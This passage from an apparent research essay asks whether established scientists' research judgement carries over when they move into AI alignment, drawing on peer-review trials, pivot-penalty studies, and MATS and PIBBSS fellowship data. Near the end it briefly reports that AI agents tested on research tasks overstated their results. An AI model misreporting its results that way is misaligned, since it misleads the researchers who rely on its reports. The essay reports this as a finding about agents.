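Li's reviewers favoured work close to their own, whereas Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers marked it down, perhaps because the procedures differed. The NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who the applicants were, and Li counted a reviewer as close only if they had cited the applicant, so close reviewers already knew the applicant's work and probably thought well of it. The medical school reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' study didn't know whose ideas they were reading. In both studies, close reviewers seem to have been the better judges, although only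 Li could check this against later results.

The 3% loss is small, but it underestimates how much expertise matters because it is the net result of losing the close reviewers' knowledge and removing their bias. The remaining reviewers would also be specialists in the committee's general area, such as the signals that pass between cells. Someone from another discipline would presumably be a much worse judge of the applications.

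People from other specialities can judge some parts of a paper well. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 randomised experiments on peer review, describes a trial at a Spanish medical journal (Cobo et al., 2007). Papers improved by about 4.5 points on a 36-item quality scale after ordinary review, and by 9.1 points when the journal added a statistician as a reviewer. A checklist for the reviewers made almost no difference.

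In a newer trial by Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025), three medical journals added a librarian who specialised in literature searches to the reviewers of some review articles. At the first decision, editors rejected 13.8 percentage points more of these manuscripts than of the others. Both trials added a reviewer, so some of the effect could come from having one more reader. The statisticians and librarians also worked within their own expertise, although the medical topics varied.

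Established scientists are therefore likely to remain good judges of the parts of a new field's work that use methods they already know. A statistician who moves to another field can still spot a bad analysis, but may not know whether the question was worth asking. Boudreau concludes that peer review filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. If even insiders find it hard to choose between several good ideas, newcomers can't be much worse at it, but they may still be worse at recognising ideas that will fail.

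### Choosing a problem

Choosing problems is probably the most important part of research taste, but researchers have tested its transfer the least. Schunn and Anderson gave their participants a question and two theories, and they note that their task did not involve developing research questions or proposing theories. Schraagen also supplied the problem, as did Voss and colleagues. These experiments therefore show how well scientists work on a given question in an unfamiliar subject, but not whether they would have chosen a good one.

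Outsiders' successes have the same limitation. On InnoCentive, companies had decided which problems were worth solving before any outside solver saw them. Newcomers who entered a subfield after its leading scientist died mostly worked on central questions that insiders had already identified. In both cases, outsiders contributed a new approach to a problem that someone else had chosen.

This part of taste may well transfer badly, because choosing a good problem requires knowing what others have already tried, why it failed, which results the field doubts and what has recently become possible. Researchers can learn some of this by reading, but scientists publish less about failures than about successes, and colleagues share much of the knowledge in conversation. A lack of this knowledge may partly explain the low conventionality of papers that follow large pivots.

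Some parts of problem selection may carry over between fields. A scientist who has led several projects has probably learned to ask what they would do with each possible result, whether the equipment and data are available, and whether the answer would change anyone's mind. These questions are useful in any field, but answering them takes knowledge of the particular field, as does applying the rule to investigate surprises. An experienced newcomer may therefore know what to ask but need a colleague to answer.

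De Rassenfosse and colleagues suspect that successful biomedical researchers are good at spotting promising topics. If so, skill at choosing problems carries over between related topics. But the researchers they studied mostly stayed in biomedicine, where they could still use much of what they knew.

The evidence favours starting with a borrowed problem over inventing one. Newcomers can ask insiders which questions they would work on if they had more time, relying on the insiders' knowledge of the field to choose a problem and on their own general skills to design the research. But the insiders may all overlook the same opportunity, which is where an outsider could be most valuable.

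### Knowing when to stop

Researchers need to know when to give up on a failing project, because stopping too late wastes months and stopping too early loses the result. Schunn and Anderson's experiment provides little evidence about this skill. Participants could stop whenever they felt they had the answer, but the group averages ranged from 34 to 38 minutes, close to the 40-minute limit, so the limit probably ended many sessions.

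The students were, however, more likely than the professors to accept the theory that fitted most of the results, because they overlooked more of the results that did not fit. Noticing such inconsistencies seems to be a general habit, and it is related to knowing whether the evidence is good enough to stop looking.

Deciding whether to abandon a project is different because it requires estimating what further effort would yield. A molecular biologist may know that a certain type of experiment often fails four times before it works, and so persist after three failures. After changing fields, the same person has no such experience to go by, and three failures could mean that the idea is wrong or that they haven't yet learned the technique.

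Scientists often let others decide when to stop a line of work. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers drop between a third and a half of rejected grant proposals, along with the work behind them. Even within their own field, researchers can be slow to notice when a method is losing its value, as machine-learning researchers were after deep learning arrived. There is no direct evidence that people are better or worse at stopping after changing fields.

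### Consistent success over a career

Some scientists produce influential work for decades. Because most researchers stay near their field, such a record could come equally from a general talent that would serve them anywhere or from good knowledge of their own field that they keep up to date.

Suppose one chemist's hit rate is 10% and another's is 5%, year after year, and then both move to neuroscience. If the difference comes from general judgement, it should persist even if their hit rates fall to 8% and 3%. If it comes entirely from knowing chemistry better, both should fall to the same level, perhaps 3%. Their records as chemists would look the same in either case, so only data on scientists who have moved to distant fields can show how much of the stronger chemist's advantage carries over.

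Hill and colleagues found that researchers who often make large pivots tend to have fewer hits whatever they work on. This suggests that something about individual researchers affects their papers both near and far from their usual subject. It could be taste, but scientists who change subjects can also keep a well-known name, a rich university and able students, all of which attract citations.

A better test would study researchers whom an outside event had pushed into new fields, and check whether those with the best earlier records also did best afterwards, compared with others who had similar resources. It would also need to judge their choice of problems separately from their citations, for example by having specialists rate the questions without knowing who chose them.

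A distinguished record is a doubtful guide to judgement on unfamiliar questions. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the most cited academics predicted the results no better than their less cited colleagues. People's effort, confidence and the ability they showed in the task itself did help to predict their accuracy. A research group could therefore test a newcomer's taste in its subject by asking them to predict the results of several experiments it has finished but not yet published, and comparing their predictions with those of its own members.

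## What the evidence predicts for established scientists entering AI alignment

Nobody seems to have measured how much impact established scientists lose when they move into AI alignment, so predictions have to rely on findings from other fields. Data on people who enter AI, and reports from programmes that bring scientists into alignment, provide a rough check on these predictions.

### Who moves into AI

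Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked 3.7 million authors of computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They sorted papers into AI, systems and theory, labelled each author every year by the area of most of their papers, and counted each change of label as a switch. Of 918,862 switches, 53.8% were into AI.

Many of these switches were probably brief. A theorist who publishes mostly on AI one year and returns to theory the next makes two switches, one of them into AI. AI is also the largest of the three areas, with over 55% of computer science papers by 2025, so many switches would be into AI anyway.

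Lu and colleagues also estimated who was most likely to move into AI. The probability peaked at the 82nd percentile of past publication output, so the people most likely to move were well established but not the most prolific. When the team measured standing by citations instead, their estimates imply that the odds of moving rise across the whole range and are about 40% higher for the most cited researchers than for the least cited.

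The probability of moving also peaked at an age of 31.8 years, which the supplement counts from a person's first paper. Lu and colleagues call these researchers mid-career, but someone 32 years past a first paper is usually in their fifties. The estimate controls for how long a person has worked in their current area, and each further year there lowers the odds of moving by about 18%. The most likely person to move is therefore a veteran who has changed area before, not someone who has spent 30 years on one subject.

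Those moves all took place within computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked at people who posted their first computer science preprint on arXiv. In 2024, 26,104 of them had previously published only in other fields, about twenty times as many as in 2010. Of these, 39.6% came from life sciences and medicine, 35.3% from engineering, 8.3% from physics and astronomy, and 3.2% from mathematics.

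Many of these newcomers probably haven't changed fields. A radiologist who co-writes one paper on reading scans with a neural network counts as a newcomer, and so does a physicist who leaves physics for good. Neither study separated alignment from the rest of AI or computer science, or measured the impact of the newcomers' later work.

### Programmes that recruit scientists into alignment

The roughly three-month PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers from other disciplines, such as neuroscience, physics, evolutionary biology and philosophy, with mentors who work on alignment. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The 2022 cohort had 20 fellows, according to PIBBSS, and PIBBSS (2026) counts more than 73 alumni so far.

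Most PIBBSS fellows are not yet established scientists. Two of the organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), describe the typical 2023 fellow in *Retrospective* as a postdoc or late-stage doctoral student. The 2024 fellows were more senior on average. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reports that six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a larger fellowship that also pairs newcomers with mentors. It counts 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents described their work as alignment research, but only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the share among all alumni would be 36%. These figures also combine students with scientists who changed fields, and people who apply to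 an alignment fellowship may well have entered the field without it.

MATS's selection rules show how people in the field discount outside experience. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. For its empirical projects, MATS multiplied each applicant's research skill score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant (MATS, *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, 2026). A score of 5 from a distant field therefore counted as 3.

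MATS chose the 40% discount by judgement, though it happens to match Hill and colleagues' estimate of the penalty for changing broad field. No other set of multipliers was noticeably better at predicting which applicants the mentors would rank for a place. That suggests the discount reflects whom mentors want, but mentors could be wrong about who would do well.

Among the 480 applicants in this analysis, research skill and mathematics best predicted the mentors' rankings. Scores for machine-learning engineering did not help predict them. This is encouraging for a physicist or mathematician who has never trained a large model, but the estimates are rough because the mentors ranked only 65 of the 480.

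Applications were a poor guide to how fellows performed. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found that application features explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. In two cohorts, MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) found that earlier publications did help predict whether fellows published after the program, but only 23 of the 108 fellows had done so by the time of the analysis. MATS (2026), the unsigned overview of these analyses, warns against reading much into any single cohort.

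### Three scientists who made the move

Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician and assistant professor at the University of Toronto, joined PIBBSS in 2024 to work on singular learning theory, which describes how models such as neural networks learn when many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Liokumovich derived further terms in a formula for free energy, a quantity that combines how well a model fits its data with how complex it is. Liokumovich also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics, to these models. PIBBSS praised the work's rigour and reported that Liokumovich planned to keep collaborating with researchers in the area.

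Matthew Clarke joined the same cohort from biomedical research and took up interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Clarke examined sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, and found that some features appear together much more often than they would if they were independent.

One mentor described the cohort's work in this area as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", probably meaning Clarke's. The average paper after a very large pivot ranks at about the 36th percentile of its field by citations. If the mentor was right, this paper did far better, though the mentor's figure is an impression rather than a citation ranking.

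Gabriel Weil, a law professor, was a fellow in 2023. In a published paper, he proposes that AI developers pay for the risks they create, through strict liability (responsibility for harm even without negligence) and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Weil and Liokumovich changed subject but kept their methods, so their moves were smaller than they look. The organisers also had reason to pick successes. PIBBSS highlighted six of its twelve 2024 projects in a report it also used to seek donations and applications. These cases show that scientists from other fields can do respectable alignment work within a few months, but they don't show how often this happens.

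### Lower impact at first

Established scientists should expect their first alignment papers to have less impact, on average, than their recent work in their own field. The evidence for this penalty is strong. Hill and colleagues found it in more than 90% of scientific fields, in patents, and among people pushed into new work by retractions.

The evidence for the size of the pivot penalty in alignment is weak. A 40% lower chance of a hit paper is a high estimate for a typical change of broad field, but it may be too low for someone whose old sources become useless. Pivot size is also a less reliable measure in computing.

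COVID-19 research is the closest parallel because it was also an urgent subject that drew in people from many disciplines. Interest in the virus helped authors publish in better journals but did not remove the pivot penalty. If alignment papers attract similar extra interest, scientists who move into the field could nearly match their old hit rate but still have a lower one than specialists.

### Methods and sources that carry over

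The loss should be smaller for scientists who can keep using their methods and much of their literature. There is strong evidence that the distance between fields matters, but much weaker evidence about which disciplines are close to alignment. A field that looks similar to alignment may not be close to it.

A neuroscientist can usually record only a small sample of cells, while an interpretability researcher can read every number in an artificial network and rerun it exactly. Methods for making the most of scarce data are therefore much less useful in interpretability, even though the two fields look similar. One 2023 fellow told Nora and Dusan that "some methods might not translate to anything useful in interpretability".

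Experimental psychologists may be closer to alignment research than they seem. Testing how a language model behaves under different instructions requires controlled comparisons and careful interpretation, which psychologists could still do well when they worked outside their speciality. But they would have to learn what tends to go wrong in experiments on models.

The distance also depends on which part of the field a person enters. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how AI safety began with the technical problem of making systems follow human intentions and later widened to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems. Lawyers and safety engineers therefore have less far to move now than they would have had ten years ago.

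AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions, might make a large pivot if they start citing alignment papers, even though both groups study the same systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that the literatures on ethics and safety are largely separate. Homophily, a measure of how far links stay within one's own group, was 83.1% in the network, and a small number of authors provided most of the connections between the two literatures.

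### Working with experienced alignment researchers

Scientists who move into alignment should face a smaller pivot penalty if they work with people who already know the field. The evidence for this is moderately strong. In biomedicine, teams with more experience of a topic produced far more hit papers, and inventors who were new to a field lost fewer citations when they worked with experts. In both cases, the experts may have chosen the most promising newcomers or projects.

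A similar pattern appears in computer science. Li and colleagues followed people who published their first paper in the field between 2010 and 2022. Of those whose first team included an established computer scientist, 70.7% published in the field again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those who started in teams of only newcomers. Many of these people were presumably students in established research groups, so the figures may not apply to a professor from another discipline.

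Alignment is short of experienced researchers. MATS had about 100 mentors and 120 places for its 2,200 applicants, and Nora and Dusan describe a shortage of mentors across the field. In 2023 they let several fellows work without a mentor.

Established scientists have an advantage here because they need less supervision. One mentor recalled that meetings with a fellow were mostly spent hearing what the fellow had found that week. A senior scientist may also bring students or funding, so an alignment researcher could gain from the collaboration too.

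### Knowing which problems matter

Established scientists entering alignment will probably most lack knowledge of which problems are worth working on. The direct evidence for this is weak, since researchers have hardly tested whether skill at choosing problems transfers between fields. The argument is that this skill depends heavily on field-specific knowledge, which in alignment is unusually hard to get from published papers.

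*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. In such a community, colleagues probably share much of what they know about failed approaches and doubtful results without publishing it.

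The topics also change quickly. Between 2020 and 2025, agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they make decisions) fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* examined. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18% to 60%.

The 2020 percentages may come from a small number of papers, and because the field has grown, a topic can lose share without shrinking. An unpopular topic can also be a neglected opportunity. But someone who chose a problem in 2020 based on the papers of the time would have had little warning of where most researchers were going.

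MATS has tried to measure judgement directly. In a test for the summer 2026 programme, 393 applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top score band and 12% of those in the bottom one. The test scores predicted the rankings about as well as applicants' overall application scores did, although the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03).

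If the test measures taste, then taste is hard to judge from an applicant's record of skills and relevant experience, and some outsiders may have plenty of it. But mentors chose whether to use the test and apparently saw the results, so high scorers may have ranked well because mentors trusted the test. The analysis also doesn't compare applicants from different home fields.

Newcomers can avoid part of the difficulty by working on a problem that others in the field have already posed. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists open problems to start from and points to a collection of computer-checked proofs, with verdicts on submitted solutions. A mathematician can therefore find out whether a solution is right without knowing anyone in the field. A correct proof may still do nothing for the safety of real systems, and the mathematician has to rely on the people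 who wrote the list to judge which problems matter for safety.

Researchers already in the field also disagree about what matters. Roytburg describes safety researchers who focus on scheming AI systems and existential risk, and ethics researchers who focus on present harms. A newcomer who takes up a problem from either group also adopts that group's view of what alignment is for.

### How alignment differs from the fields in the studies

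In a young field, newcomers have less experience to catch up with. By Alnor's estimates from biomedicine, if a newcomer to a topic and a specialist who starts with 32 papers on it both write four a year, the newcomer still has 34% lower odds of a hit after four years. If the specialist starts with only eight papers, as may be common in alignment, the newcomer's odds are 14% lower. This assumes that experience has the same effect in alignment as in biomedicine.

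Insiders' knowledge also loses value sooner in a rapidly changing field, as machine-learning researchers found when deep learning displaced older methods. But a newcomer's knowledge will age just as fast, so a scientist who spends three years studying one approach before publishing may find that other researchers have dropped it.

Publishing on forums lets a newcomer get comments from specialists within days, without first persuading an editor, but a university in the old field may give no credit for a forum post, however influential it is. Preprints can also be hard for outsiders to post. Li and colleagues note that since January 2026, arXiv has automatically approved new submitters only if they have an institutional email address and have already published in the relevant area. Others, such as a biologist with no computer science preprints, need someone in the field to vouch for them personally.

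Formal review in AI has also become less expert. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews from computing conferences and found that reviewers' average confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Less certain reviewers may be less likely to reject a newcomer's paper for departing slightly from custom, but they are also less likely to spot its mistakes, so the newcomer learns less from the review.

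The most important difference is that people who enter alignment often want to reduce the risk from AI, which citations measure badly. A report that leads one company to fix a dangerous flaw might receive ten citations, while a popular set of test questions might receive thousands without making AI any safer. A scientist could therefore do more good after moving to alignment even if their work is cited less.

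That is a reason to doubt the size of the predicted loss, but not to ignore the loss, since inventors and investors also value work less on average when it follows a large pivot.

### What AI agents do to the penalty

AI agents now do much of the engineering in AI research, but their judgement lags behind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a test of agents on two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

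In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could match a recent training method they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

Whether this helps newcomers depends on what they lack. Suppose a project takes a specialist eight weeks of engineering and four weeks of judgement (choosing the question, designing the test and interpreting the result), and agents then cut the engineering to one week for everyone.

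| | Specialist | Newcomer who programs badly | Newcomer who programs well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering without agents | 8 weeks | 24 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Judgement | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total without agents | 12 weeks | 30 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Total with agents | 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 9 weeks |

Both newcomers now finish much sooner than before. The one who programs badly used to take 2.5 times as long as the specialist and now takes 1.4 times as long, while the one who programs well but doesn't know the field has gone from 1.3 times as long to 1.8 times.

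The penalty may be smaller for many senior scientists because they resemble the first newcomer. They direct other people's work and may not have programmed for years, and an agent can stand in for a team they do not have. They have also spent decades checking the results of overly optimistic students, which is useful with agents that overstate their results.

The penalty could also grow, because specialists have the same AI agents as newcomers. Hits are a fixed share of all papers, so if everyone produces more, nobody's share of the hits grows. Differences between researchers will then depend more on judgement, including the local knowledge that newcomers lack. In 23 interviews by MATS in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders said AI automation was raising the standard for human contributions.

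AI agents will probably shorten the time to a newcomer's first alignment paper without much improving its chance of being a hit. This prediction is weak because it assumes that agents' judgement will continue to lag. If it catches up, newcomers could rely on agents for good judgement, but specialists' own judgement would also be less of an advantage.

### When the move pays

A lower chance of success can still be worth accepting if success in the new field is worth more. Let *d* be the proportion by which a move cuts the chance that a paper becomes a hit. If the scientist writes as many papers as before, the move pays when:

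value of a hit in alignment / value of a hit at home > 1 / (1 − *d*)

If moving to alignment cuts a scientist's hit rate by 40%, say from one in every 20 papers to one in every 33, each hit must be worth about 1.7 times as much (1 / 0.6) to make up for the loss.

The table shows results for different sizes of the cut, based on the estimates from Hill and colleagues' data. The last column assumes the scientist also writes 20% fewer papers.

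| Fall in the chance of a hit | Basis for the figure | Break-even value | Break-even value with 20% fewer papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Papers by the same person, moderate move | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 30% | Papers by different people, moderate move | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 40% | Typical change of broad field, high estimate | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 56% | Papers with the very largest pivots | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 66% | Researchers whom retractions pushed to move | 2.9 | 3.7 |

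The table treats the loss as permanent, but it should shrink as the scientist learns the field. Suppose that for the first three years the scientist writes 20% fewer papers and each is 40% less likely to be a hit, and that after that output returns to normal but each paper is still 20% less likely to be a hit. For a scientist with five working years left, the move breaks even if a hit in alignment is worth 1.6 times a hit in their original field. With ten years left the ratio is 1.4, and with 20 years it is 1.3. A move shortly before retirement therefore needs a stronger justification than the same move in mid-career.

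A scientist's prospects in the old field matter as much as the pivot penalty. If moving to alignment would mean 40% fewer hits, but staying would also mean 25% fewer because the old field is running out of good questions, then a hit in alignment has to be worth only 1.25 times as much as a hit in the old field for the move to break even.

Some scientists expect their own field to become less attractive. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey with about 260 respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The most worried may have been the most likely to answer, and an established mathematician with a permanent post may have much less reason to leave than these early-career researchers.

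AI can also make staying in one's field more attractive. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, found that papers outside computer science tend to receive more citations if they cite AI research. Senior researchers gained more than juniors from citing any AI work. Better scientists may take up AI sooner, so citing it may not cause the gain. But a biologist considering alignment is comparing it with a future in biology that includes AI, so a hit paper in alignment would have to be worth more to justify the move.

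Whether a hit in alignment is worth 1.7 times one in a scientist's original field depends on what the scientist values, so no study can settle it. Someone who wants hits only to advance their career will probably value them about equally in both fields, and for them moving isn't worthwhile. Someone who thinks alignment research could prevent a catastrophe may value a hit there at a far higher multiple than any in the table.

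The ratio also depends on what other researchers would have found anyway. Suppose a hit does equal good in either field, but others would soon have produced 60% of the scientist's hits in the home field and only 30% of those in alignment. Each hit then adds, on average, 0.4 of its full value in the home field and 0.7 in alignment. The ratio is 1.75, just enough to justify a 40% loss.

Borrowing a problem from specialists weakens this argument, because they may be about to solve it themselves. The safest problems to borrow are those that specialists consider important but lack the time or training to work on, such as a question that needs a mathematician.

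A scientist can also try alignment before leaving the old field. A three-month trial takes only 2.5% of a remaining ten-year career. It may still be expensive, since PIBBSS (2026) pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation, much less than many professors earn. The trial is unlikely to produce a hit paper, because it ends before the scientist has learned the field. But it shows how the person performs on real alignment problems, which MATS could predict only poorly from applications.
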